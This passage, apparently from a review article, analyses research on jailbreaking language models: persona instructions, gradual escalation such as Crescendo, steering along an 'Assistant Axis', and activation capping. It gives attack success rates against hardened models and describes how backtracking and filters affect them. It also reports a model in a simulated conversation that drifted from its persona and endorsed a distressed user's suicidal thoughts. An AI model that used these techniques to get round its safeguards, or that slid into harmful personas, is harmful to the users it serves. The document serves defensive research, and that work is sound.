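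There is less information on other developers' models. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. These figures are secondhand, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. The increase may reflect repeated attempts as well as the gradual effect of a long conversation, since an attack over several turns can give the attacker more chances to try something different.

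Many companies run separate filters on users' requests and the model's answers to block whatever looks dangerous, which complicates all such measurements. Anthropic left its additional safeguards out of the conversation tests above, so those results are more informative about the model itself. In a separate cybersecurity test with the safeguards on, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information for only 2 of 200 queries to Fable 5.1. That is a good result for the product, but either the model or a filter could have stopped the other 198.

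A filter can hide the fact that a long prompt has displaced a model's trained persona. If the prompt makes the model answer harmfully 60% of the time and the filter catches 95% of those answers, users will see harmful answers only 3% of the time. With this filter, the measured rate can't exceed 5% however long the prompt becomes. The product therefore has no half-dose (the prompt length at which half the answers are harmful), even though the model underneath has passed its half-dose. Anyone who finds a kind of request that the filter misses will get harmful answers 60% of the time.

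Filters also screen for particular kinds of content, usually dangerous information, so they could miss an assistant that had become insulting or had started to claim a different identity. The most useful tests of the assistant persona therefore run the model without filters and report results both with and without the developer's system prompt.

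## How much can one persona instruction do?

One instruction to play a different character can change a model's answers as much as a novel-length prompt, so a user does not need hundreds of examples. Since 2023, researchers have measured the effect of persona modulation, which means instructing a model to take on a character that is likely to comply with harmful requests.

### The original experiment

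Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and an open model called Vicuna-33B. They listed 43 categories of harm that developers prohibit. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, five characters who would give a harmful answer, and three instructions for each character. The researchers sampled three answers per instruction, which made 1,935 answers per model. They also asked each question 20 times without any character:

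| Model | Harmful answers with a persona | Harmful answers without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 0.23% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.9% | 0.23% |

Shah and colleagues describe the change in GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. That figure is very sensitive to small changes in the baseline, where 0.23% of 860 answers is only two harmful answers. One more harmful answer there would have made the increase 122-fold, and one fewer would have made it 365-fold.

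The rates of harmful answers measured with a persona are probably too low. GPT-4 was also the judge, and when checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, it missed about a third of the harmful ones, while 91% of those it flagged were harmful. If these error rates apply to GPT-4's own answers, correcting for them raises its rate of harmful answers with one persona instruction from under half to about 59%.

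Some of the questions are innocent on their own, such as one about the roles of men and women in society and another asking for lesser-known facts about current events. A normal assistant would answer these harmlessly instead of refusing, so the low rates without a persona don't only reflect refusals. The persona instruction also tells the model what kind of answer to give, so the experiment partly tests whether the model adopts the persona and partly whether it follows instructions. Asking outright for the harmful content, without a persona, would help separate the two.

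### The same prompts on newer models

Lu and colleagues reused this material in 2026 on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona instruction and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful with the instruction, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone.

These rates are higher than those from 2023, but a different model judged the answers, so they don't show that models have become easier to displace. The three models tested were medium-sized open models, not frontier models. None had reasoning training except Qwen, whose thinking mode the researchers turned off. The method had been public for more than two years, so developers of current frontier models have had time to train against it. The results show that newer models can still be vulnerable to old persona instructions.

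### What is the dose of an instruction?

Claude 2 is apparently the model that Anil and colleagues call Claude 2.0. In their many-shot experiment, 205 examples raised its average rate of harmful answers to 59%. In a separate experiment with different questions and judges, a single persona instruction produced a rate of 61%. Most of the requests in the many-shot experiment were probably harder to get the model to answer.

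Comparing changes in odds is fairer. In the three newer models, the persona instruction multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by between about 40 (when the rate rose from 4.5% to 65.3%) and about 1,500 (when it rose from 0.5% to 88.5%). Going from 1 to 205 examples multiplied the average odds for Claude 2.0 by about 500, although the starting rate is based on only three harmful answers. The two kinds of pressure therefore had roughly similar effects, but the examples took far more text.

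This makes sense if the model treats its prompt as evidence about who is speaking, because an instruction names the character directly. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, an instruction could add a fixed amount to the starting log odds, as steering does. For the imaginary model with a half-dose of 48 examples, an instruction that multiplied the odds by 40 would reduce the half-dose to about 26, and one that multiplied them by 1,500 would reduce it to about 11.

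Nobody seems to have tested whether the effects of instructions and examples add up this simply. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes don't, since a single ordinary exchange made an instruction to drop all restrictions much more effective.

The bigger problem for a dose-response curve is that an instruction is either present or absent. With only two doses, an experimenter can see that the response passed 50% but not where. One solution is to write instructions of different strengths. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that expressed a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The strength of the trait in the model's activations rose roughly linearly with the level. However, this measures how the model represents the prompt, not how it behaves, and the distance between "level 2" and "level 3" depends on whoever wrote the prompts.

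### Building the Assistant Axis

Another solution is to apply the pressure inside the model, where the experimenter can set it to any value. This requires a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to being the assistant. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. Lu and colleagues found such a direction, the Assistant Axis, in six steps:

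1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each.
2. The model under study answered 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A second language model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. The researchers dropped the answers without role-play, and kept a role only if at least ten answers remained in one of the other two groups.
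4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of a role's answers, separately for full and partial role-play. Each average is a list of numbers called a role vector. A role could have two of them, so the 275 roles gave between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.
5. The model answered the same questions as itself, and the researchers averaged these activations in the same way.
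6. They subtracted the average of the full role-play vectors from the default average.

The difference is the Assistant Axis. If v is this direction scaled to length 1 and h is the model's activation at some point, the projection h·v is the model's position on the axis. Higher values mean the activation is more like the default assistant's and less like those produced during role-play.

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the axis matters to the model. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Lu and colleagues applied it to the role vectors without the default assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and it was close to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarity above 0.71,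 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on this direction, but much nearer the middle on the next nine.

The axis accounts for only part of the difference between answers. All the role components together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the rest presumably reflects subject and wording. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant persona.

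The choice of roles has little effect on the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. The language of the prompts matters much more. When they translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages, the similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

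### Steering as a graded dose

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations at every token, so that the projection changes by a chosen amount s:

h ← h + s·v

Unlike an instruction, this dose has a natural zero, and the experimenter can double it or reverse its sign. Lu and colleagues scaled it to the average size of the activations at that layer.

They tested how steering affects a model's identity with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models often play only partially. Each role had four system prompts, followed by one of five questions such as "Who are you?". Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to give up their identity as an AI, but they became different things:

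| Model | Without steering | Steered away from the assistant | Steered very far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Often speaks as a human in the role, but admits to role-playing if asked | Most likely of the three to leave the assistant, for human and nonhuman characters about equally | Mystical, poetic speech |
| Gemma 2 27B | Usually plays the role as an AI | Mostly nonhuman characters, rarely human ones | Mystical, poetic speech |
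| Qwen 3 32B | Consistently calls itself an AI | Mostly humans, with invented birthplaces and careers | Often still human, sometimes mystical |

A single curve showing the share of answers outside the assistant persona would hide these differences. As the dose increases, the model leaves the assistant persona more often, and it may also pass through one kind of character on the way to another. A half-dose measured with "Who are you?" therefore shows when the model stops being the assistant, but not which character replaces it.

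Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks in all three models. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was playing an eco-extremist and suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but when steered towards the assistant it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, and strong enough steering in that direction degraded the text.

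Yoo and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen 3 32B, combining one well-known persona instruction with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help in 51.1% of its answers without steering. That rate fell to 22.9% with a steering strength of 0.75 towards the assistant, and rose to 57.7% with a strength of 0.50 away from it.

Steering had a larger effect per unit towards the assistant than away from it. Steering by 0.75 towards the assistant divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 3.5. If steering changed the log odds by the same amount per unit in both directions, steering by 0.50 away from the assistant would have raised the rate of harmful answers to about 71%. The additive rule that Bigelow and colleagues found for yes-or-no questions doesn't seem to hold here. The persona instruction may already have moved the model most of the way out of its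 assistant persona, or steering may have garbled some answers that would otherwise have been harmful.

The average across languages also includes Chinese, in which the persona instruction never produced an answer with the highest harm score. The average for the other eight languages was about 57%. The model's weights were the same in every language, and the instruction differed only in translation. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen's developer is Chinese and probably used more Chinese training data than the language's share of the web would suggest. They also suggest that the assistant persona in Chinese may be defined partly by following rules. Either could explain the resistance, but so could a translation that works poorly as a jailbreak, since no native speakers checked the translations.

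### Doses for single traits

The Assistant Axis measures one broad contrast, but experimenters can build directions for narrower ones. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced a method for finding directions for individual traits such as sycophancy. The experimenter writes pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and has the model answer the same questions under both. The persona vector for that trait is the average activation under the first set of prompts minus the average under the second. The method needs no list of roles, and a judge can score the strength of the trait in each answer from 0 to 100, so experimenters can compare degrees of pressure with degrees of response.

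Trait scores generally rise with steering strength. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards and away from the ten poles of the Big Five personality traits, and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all found that trait expression increased strongly with steering strength. It tested only four strengths, enough to show the direction of the effect but not the shape of the curve. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits at six steering strengths from 0 to 2.5.

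The same steering strength can affect different traits by different amounts. *Persona Dosing* (2026) addresses this with a method that lets the user request an average trait score, then chooses the strength that should produce it. For seven traits, the calibrated strengths produced intermediate scores on new questions, although only within the range the model could reach. This is practical for controlling a model, but it would be circular as a measure of resistance, because every model has the same dose-response curve if the dose is defined by the response it produces.

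### Distance from the assistant and harm

Steering shows that moving a model along the axis changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a model's position on the axis predicts harm when an ordinary prompt, rather than steering, has put it there. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, and the researchers recorded its position. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The combinations make 1.21 million conversations.

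The further a model was from the assistant persona in the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so that distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The 2,750 first turns share only 275 roles, so the data contain fewer than 2,750 independent observations.

This relationship is one-sided, so a correlation coefficient summarises it poorly. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, whereas models far from it did so only some of the time. The clearest case is the angel and the demon, which were about equally far away but differed in harm. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the new character then determines whether it happens.

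*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared a model's preferences among 500 tasks under 16 personas. Only the "evil" persona's preferences correlated negatively with those of the model without a persona. A character can evidently differ from the assistant and still have broadly similar preferences. A monitoring alarm based only on distance from the assistant persona would therefore go off for many harmless characters. Adding a persona vector for malice might reduce the false alarms.

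The effect of a persona instruction may also depend on how close the model's default is to role-play. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default answers are closer to role-play in low-resource languages, which have less text on the web. When the persona instruction produced a harmful answer, the activations had moved from their default position by 5.7% of their average size in low-resource languages, compared with 8.0% in high-resource ones. This is consistent with a smaller shift being enough to displace the assistant persona in low-resource languages. But the comparison covers only three low-resource and two high-resource languages, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

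### Activation capping

If harmful answers rarely occur near the assistant end of the axis, a developer could try to keep the model there. Constant steering is a crude way to do this because it also changes answers that were fine. Lu and colleagues therefore propose activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 4, an activation with a projection of 1 moves up to 4, while one with a projection of 5 stays at 5. Steering by 3 would move them to 4 and 8. The name is slightly confusing because the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.

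Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped neighbouring layers at once, using 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections collected from default and role-play answers, which was roughly the position of the average default answer. With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

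A 60% reduction is a good result for a method that requires no further training, but it would only bring harmful response rates down from 65% to 89% to about 26% to 35%, compared with at most 4.5% without a persona instruction. So the instruction probably also acts through something other than the model's position on this axis. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one, apparently on the same kind of prompts they had used to choose it. The reduction could be smaller on new prompts, and an attacker who knew about the cap could look for harmful personas that are close to the assistant.

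The benchmark results may not extend beyond English either. Yoo and colleagues found that English was the only language in which Qwen's average default answer was above the English threshold. In all 30 other languages, capping would push even ordinary answers towards the English assistant, most strongly in languages with the least text on the web. A developer using the method in another language would probably have to set a separate threshold and repeat the benchmarks.

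## Does gradual escalation work by accumulation?

In gradual escalation, the user begins with a harmless question related to the real goal, builds on the model's answers, and asks for slightly more each time, until the model provides something it would have refused at the start. Unlike a persona instruction, this approach never tells the model which character to play. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced a well-known version called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

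Gradual escalation could work in at least two ways. Pressure could accumulate, with each turn adding pressure that stays in the context and makes the model steadily more willing to help with harm, as happens when a prompt contains more examples. Alternatively, the model's willingness may hardly change, and the earlier turns may only make the last step look ordinary. A request that refers back to something the model has just discussed may contain nothing alarming in itself.

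If pressure accumulates, a blunt version of the final request should become more likely to succeed with each turn, and should succeed after enough of them. If the earlier turns only disguise the last step, the blunt version should fail no matter how long the conversation has lasted. We can treat the number of turns as a dose, like the number of examples, only if pressure accumulates.

### Removing turns from one conversation

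Russinovich and colleagues tested how much earlier turns contribute on Llama 2 70B chat, an open model from 2023. They took a three-request conversation already known to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, a fairly mild goal, and left out some of the requests. They then read the probabilities of the first word of the model's reply instead of sampling answers. They counted "Sure" as compliance and "I" as refusal, because this model's refusals usually began with "I".

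| Earlier requests in the context | Request tested | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second | 36.2% |
| First | Second | 99.99% |
| Second | Third | 17.3% |
| First and second | Third | 99.9% |
| First and second | Third, reworded to name the word it asks for | Below 1% |

The first four rows look like accumulation. The first request made the second one almost certain to succeed, and it still made a large difference two turns later. But it may have affected the third request only indirectly, by changing how the model answered the second.

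The last row is hard to reconcile with accumulation. With the same context as in the row above, the model almost always refused when the request named the word instead of referring back to it. If the earlier turns had made the model generally willing to swear, or had replaced the assistant with a cruder character, the wording should have mattered much less. However, Russinovich and colleagues didn't report how often the blunt request succeeds with no earlier turns. If it succeeds one time in a million, the earlier turns could have made compliance thousands of times more likely and still left it below 1%.

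All five numbers come from a single conversation, which the researchers chose because it worked. The 99.9% for the full sequence was therefore expected, and only the drops after a change are informative. The first word of a reply is also an imperfect measure, since a model can begin with "Sure" and then write something harmless.

In a second test, Russinovich and colleagues cut the model's own answer to the second request down to its first sentence, then restored it one sentence at a time, measuring at each step the probability that the model would comply with the third request. The probability rose as the answer grew, and the fourth sentence raised it the most. When they deleted that sentence, the probability still reached 100%, and deleting other influential sentences had similar results.

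This is the paper's best evidence for accumulation, because no single sentence was necessary, but it concerns sentences within one answer rather than turns. The rise was also interrupted when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial, which a simple count would miss. A short reminder could outweigh much more opposing text, as with the warnings that protected Claude 2.0 from hundreds of examples.

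Russinovich and colleagues conclude that a model's own output is more effective than the user explicitly stating the goal. But their comparison changed the wording of the last request and kept the author of the earlier text the same. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter would have to keep the text the same and attribute it to the user.

### Escalation against a hardened model

Many defenses target harmful requests that arrive in a single prompt, and escalation can get past them. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, with a version that had received extra training with "circuit breakers". This training changes the model's activations on harmful text so that it tends to produce nonsense instead of help. The defense's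 developers had found that single-prompt attacks unlike those in its training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

For each of ten harmful goals, Bullwinkel and colleagues had another language model conduct 20 escalating conversations with each version of the model. Each conversation could last up to ten turns, and the attacking model could backtrack up to ten times by erasing a refused request and rewording it. An automatic scorer rated 54.2% of the attacks on the hardened model as successful, compared with 64.2% on the original.

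The hardening evidently protected much less against escalation than against single prompts, but the 54.2% figure is uncertain. The automatic scores did not always match Bullwinkel and colleagues' definition of success, and the researchers don't report how often the two differed or in which direction. For their detailed analysis, they therefore carried out five attacks by hand and checked the results themselves.

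The percentages also seem to leave out some runs. With 20 runs per goal, every result should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. The figures for the hardened model fit 83 successes in 153 runs, about three quarters of the planned 200. If all the missing runs were failures, the success rate would be about 42%. With so few runs, the 10-point difference between the two versions could also be due to chance. Even at 42%, the attack would succeed against the hardened model more than ten times as often as single prompts do.

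Success also varied widely around the average, depending on the goal. On the hardened model, it ranged from 7% for one request about an improvised weapon to over 90% for one kind of abusive fiction. A half-dose measured in turns would depend on the type of harm at least as much as one measured in examples does.

### Does the conversation look harmless to the model?

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the model's activations to investigate why escalation works. They trained a classifier only on single-prompt exchanges to distinguish the activations for harmful answers from those for harmless ones, and it was more than 99% accurate on new examples. They then applied it to the final harmful answer in each of the five attacks they had carried out by hand, keeping the answer the same while varying how many of the preceding exchanges were in the context.

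The classifier labelled less of the answer as harmful when more of the conversation came before it, and the share usually fell sharply once the researchers included one earlier exchange. The researchers suggest that each request lacks explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a "benign" region from turn to turn, and the model complies because nothing triggers a refusal. This supports the hypothesis that escalation makes the last step look ordinary. The sharp early drop also suggests that the most recent exchange accounts for much of the effect.

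Another possible explanation is that the classifier labels any answer as less harmful after a few exchanges, whatever they contained, because it was not trained on multi-turn conversations. Placing the same answer after harmless small talk would test this. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may detect some difference other than harmfulness.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They used three attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and looked for a direction in the activations that separates conversations with a harmful goal from those with a harmless one. The separation became clearer in later turns. It was clearest with the whole conversation in context, and generally weaker when they removed the earlier turns or merged everything into one message. They concluded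 that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model.

Both results could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the model's answer with a classifier trained on single prompts. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their best results with directions built from complete conversations. A model could represent a conversation's drift toward harm in a form that a single-prompt classifier can't detect. If the model's refusals depend on signals it learned from single prompts, it might still comply.

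Husieva and Alvarez offer some support for this. They found that the direction separating harmful goals from harmless ones had little in common with the direction separating successful attacks from failed ones. But, as they point out, a clearer separation in later turns may only mean that the requests had become more explicit by then. Their results are also correlational, since they did not change the activations to see whether the model would start refusing.

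Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the model's earlier replies are presented as its own, which the earlier experiment left open. They put the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead prevented the model from using the content of its earlier replies, the classifier rated the final answer as more harmful in some of the five conversations, but the rating changed little in others.

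This is evidence against one version of the persona explanation. If escalation worked by leading the model to infer that it is the kind of assistant that complies, replies labelled as its own should have more effect than the same words labelled as a user's. In these five conversations, the label made little difference compared with the content. However, the older *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on how the input is structured, so the role of labels may vary between models.

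### More turns also mean more attempts

Repeated attempts alone can make success rise with the number of turns. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of success and the earlier turns make no difference. The chance of at least one success in k requests is then

1 − 0.9^k

or 10% after one request, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The half-dose would be about 6.6 turns, although no pressure had accumulated. A rising curve is therefore no evidence of accumulation until one has compared it with the curve for repeated attempts.

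Published success rates often combine several layers of attempts. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated version of Crescendo ten times on each of 50 tasks, with up to ten rounds per run. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, but 98% of tasks succeeded at least once in ten runs. For prompts containing 100 harmful examples, the corresponding figures were 37% and 86%. Only the first figure in each pair describes what one conversation can do, and even one conversation includes several requests.

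Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much such differences matter. They ran five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench under two budgets. The generous budget followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 requests. The limited one allowed ten requests in total, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts. They also checked the successes with three different automatic judges. These are the results for Crescendo, where the last column counts an attack only if all three judges agreed:

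| Model | Generous budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.3% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |

With the smaller budget, Crescendo's results changed by only a few points, which is within the margin of error. Two of the other methods, which can restart with a new plan or switch to a new approach, lost between 16 and 36 points. So the repeated-attempts objection is strong for methods that search through many plans, but retries after the tenth request don't explain most of Crescendo's success. Retries within the first ten requests could still explain much of it, since even the smaller budget allowed them. A direct test would compare one conversation of ten escalating requests with ten separate conversations that each make the same request once.

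For some methods, the choice of judge affected the measured success rate more than the budget did. One of them, which also escalates in small steps, had a reported success rate of 93.1% on Llama 3 8B by its own judge, but all three judges agreed on success for only 25.2% of the attacks. Partial answers are common in escalating conversations, and a lenient judge will count many of them as complete. This stops the conversation at an earlier turn, which lowers the apparent half-dose.

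Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with those of the other methods. The component that writes the next request accounted for most of the variation in success, while rules for rewording failed requests and for deciding when to retry had moderate effects. The two methods that did best under controlled conditions both base each request on the model's latest answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this adaptation explains the two methods' advantage, though the methods also differ in other ways.

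If that is right, turns are a problematic unit of dose. In the many-shot experiments, the researchers fixed the examples in advance, so the model's behavior didn't affect how many it received. An adaptive attacker responds to the model's behavior, like a doctor who adjusts a drug until the patient responds, so resistant models receive more turns and different requests. The number of turns needed to succeed therefore depends partly on the model's resistance, and plotting success against it doesn't give a dose-response curve.

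### Success by turn

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) provides the largest dataset on when escalation succeeds. It covers 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models, with up to eight turns and two backtracks per attack. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded, taking 3.3 turns on average. All the failures lasted eight turns, because an attack counted as a failure only when it reached the limit.

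A naive comparison would therefore make longer conversations look safer than they are. Ozmen and Majumdar show how large this bias can be. They represented each conversation as a path through a space of meanings and trained classifiers to predict success from the path's shape. The classifiers ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 99% of the time, but almost entirely because failures had longer paths. When the researchers cut all the conversations to six turns, the figure fell to between 65% and 70%, where 50% would be chance.

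Some of the remaining signal appeared early. From the first two turns alone, the best classifier ranked the pairs correctly 61% of the time, while a standard safety filter did no better than chance. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest that the shape of the path reflects the model gradually conceding. It could also reflect what the attacker wanted or which model was answering, since success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across the four models.

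A better measure of accumulation is the hazard, which is the chance that a conversation succeeds at a given turn if it has not succeeded before. Accumulating pressure should make the hazard rise. Ozmen and Majumdar don't report the hazard, but their totals allow a rough calculation. The 2,926 conversations in the six-turn comparison appear to be all those that lasted at least six turns, and 21.9% of them later succeeded:

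| Turns | Conversations at the start | Successes | Average hazard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 7,525 | About 4,600 | 17% |
| 6 to 8 | 2,926 | About 640 | 8% |

The hazard fell by half instead of rising. One reason may be the same averaging problem as in the curves for examples, because easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. If half of the conversations had a 40% chance of success at every turn and the other half had a 5% chance, with no accumulation in either group, the average hazard would be 16% in the first five turns and 7% in the next three, almost exactly as observed. So accumulation isn't needed to explain the data, although the same sorting could hide a rise within individual conversations.

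The calculation also puts the half-dose for these four models together at roughly five recorded turns or fewer, because the attack had succeeded in about 61% of the conversations by the end of the fifth turn. This estimate applies only to this attacker, judge and mixture of goals.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use for the time until death or relapse, handles turn limits properly. If h(u) is the hazard at turn u, the share of conversations that are still safe after t turns is

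S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the half-dose is the turn at which S(t) falls to 50%. A conversation that reaches the limit counts as safe up to that point, with its later fate unknown. Statisticians call this censoring. Treating such a conversation as one that could never have failed would make the model look safer than it is.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to models that accept both images and text, with a limit of ten turns. On some of its test sets, fewer than half of the original models' conversations were still safe by turn ten, so the half-dose fell within the limit. Additional safety training moved failures to later turns or beyond the limit. A single success rate at turn ten would not distinguish a model that fails on the first turn from one that fails on the tenth.

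In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged nine models' correct answers to factual questions up to eight times, using tactics such as emotional appeals and claims of expertise, and recorded when each model first gave a wrong answer. Their survival analysis found that an abrupt change from one message to the next sharply raised the risk of a first wrong answer at each turn, but a larger total change over the conversation lowered it.

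Taken literally, the second finding contradicts accumulation, since models were most resistant in the conversations that had moved furthest. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt after several shifts. But the total movement can only grow while the conversation continues, so conversations with resistant models have more time to build up a large total. This is a particular concern for the statistical models in the study that summarize each conversation with a single total. The study also measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and pressure to change a factual answer may work quite differently from a gradual approach to a forbidden request.

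### What an erased refusal changes

Backtracking makes turns even harder to count. Ozmen and Majumdar's records leave out the erased exchanges, so a success after three recorded turns may have taken five requests. Under Bullwinkel and colleagues' limits, a ten-turn conversation could have involved up to 20 requests if backtracks did not count as turns.

Erasing a refusal also changes the pressure on the model, because the refusal might have made it more likely to refuse again. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in three small open models by asking series of similar questions from two datasets of requests that a model may refuse. On one dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous question and 33% of the time after answering it. The other dataset gave almost the same result. Refusal carried over more strongly than factual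 errors or flattery of the user.

If the earlier reply causes the whole difference, a backtrack raises an attacker's chance of an answer from 10% to 67% by removing a refusal and restoring the context before it. But the reply's effect is probably smaller, because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one question about weapons will tend to refuse the next one whatever it said before. When they shuffled the questions so that the topic changed from turn to turn, the difference faded. They interpret this as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but the difference would also fade if the model simply gave similar answers to similar questions.

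Even if these numbers are taken at face value, the influence of a reply fades over later turns. In Simhi and colleagues' simplest model, each reply depends only on the question and on whether the previous reply was a refusal. A reply's influence then shrinks to 57% of its size with each turn, leaving about 19% after three turns and 6% after five. Compliance in the first turn would hardly matter by the tenth, unless the turns in between had carried its influence forward.

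To treat the number of turns as a dose, an experimenter would therefore have to count every request, including those the attacker erased, and report the hazard at each turn along with the limit. The requests should follow a fixed script, so that resistant models don't receive a different treatment. Some conversations should keep their refusals, since a user who can't edit the history has to continue with them in the context. The experimenter should also ask for the goal bluntly at several points, using separate copies of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect later turns. This would show whether the model has become more willing or has only failed to recognize the last step.

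## Do ordinary long conversations displace the assistant, and does it return?

A model can drift away from its assistant persona even when the user isn't trying to change it. To find which kinds of conversation cause this, Lu and colleagues simulated ordinary chats with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 as the user. The chats covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user characters and generated 20 topics per character, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They gave the tested model no system prompt and recorded its position on the Assistant Axis at every turn.

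In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

Some of these conversations also ended badly. In one case study, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, but later claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually endorsed their suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which keeps the model near the assistant end of the axis, the model recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. So the drift probably contributed to the harm. But a lower position on the axis doesn't always indicate a problem, because a warm reply to a grieving person may just sound less like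 a consultant.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. They ran a regression on about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used these numbers to predict the model's position in its next reply and how far it had moved since its previous one. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in movement.

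If that is right, drift shouldn't accumulate, and a practical question should bring the assistant back at once. But the result is hard to interpret because successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, and two opposite toy models both reproduce it.

In the first toy model, which has no memory, each position depends only on the latest message and random error. The message explains 65% of the variation in position. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about 33% of the variation in the change between replies. That share falls to 10% if the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, because similar messages produce similar positions.

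The second toy model includes only accumulation. Half of the conversations are therapy-like, and each message in them moves the language model one unit further from the assistant. Messages in the other half have no effect. Each measured position has a random error of about one unit. The kind of conversation can be identified from its latest message, and that alone predicts the position fairly well.

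| | Variation in position explained | Variation in change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 53–77% | 10% |
| No memory, similar successive messages | 65% | 10% |
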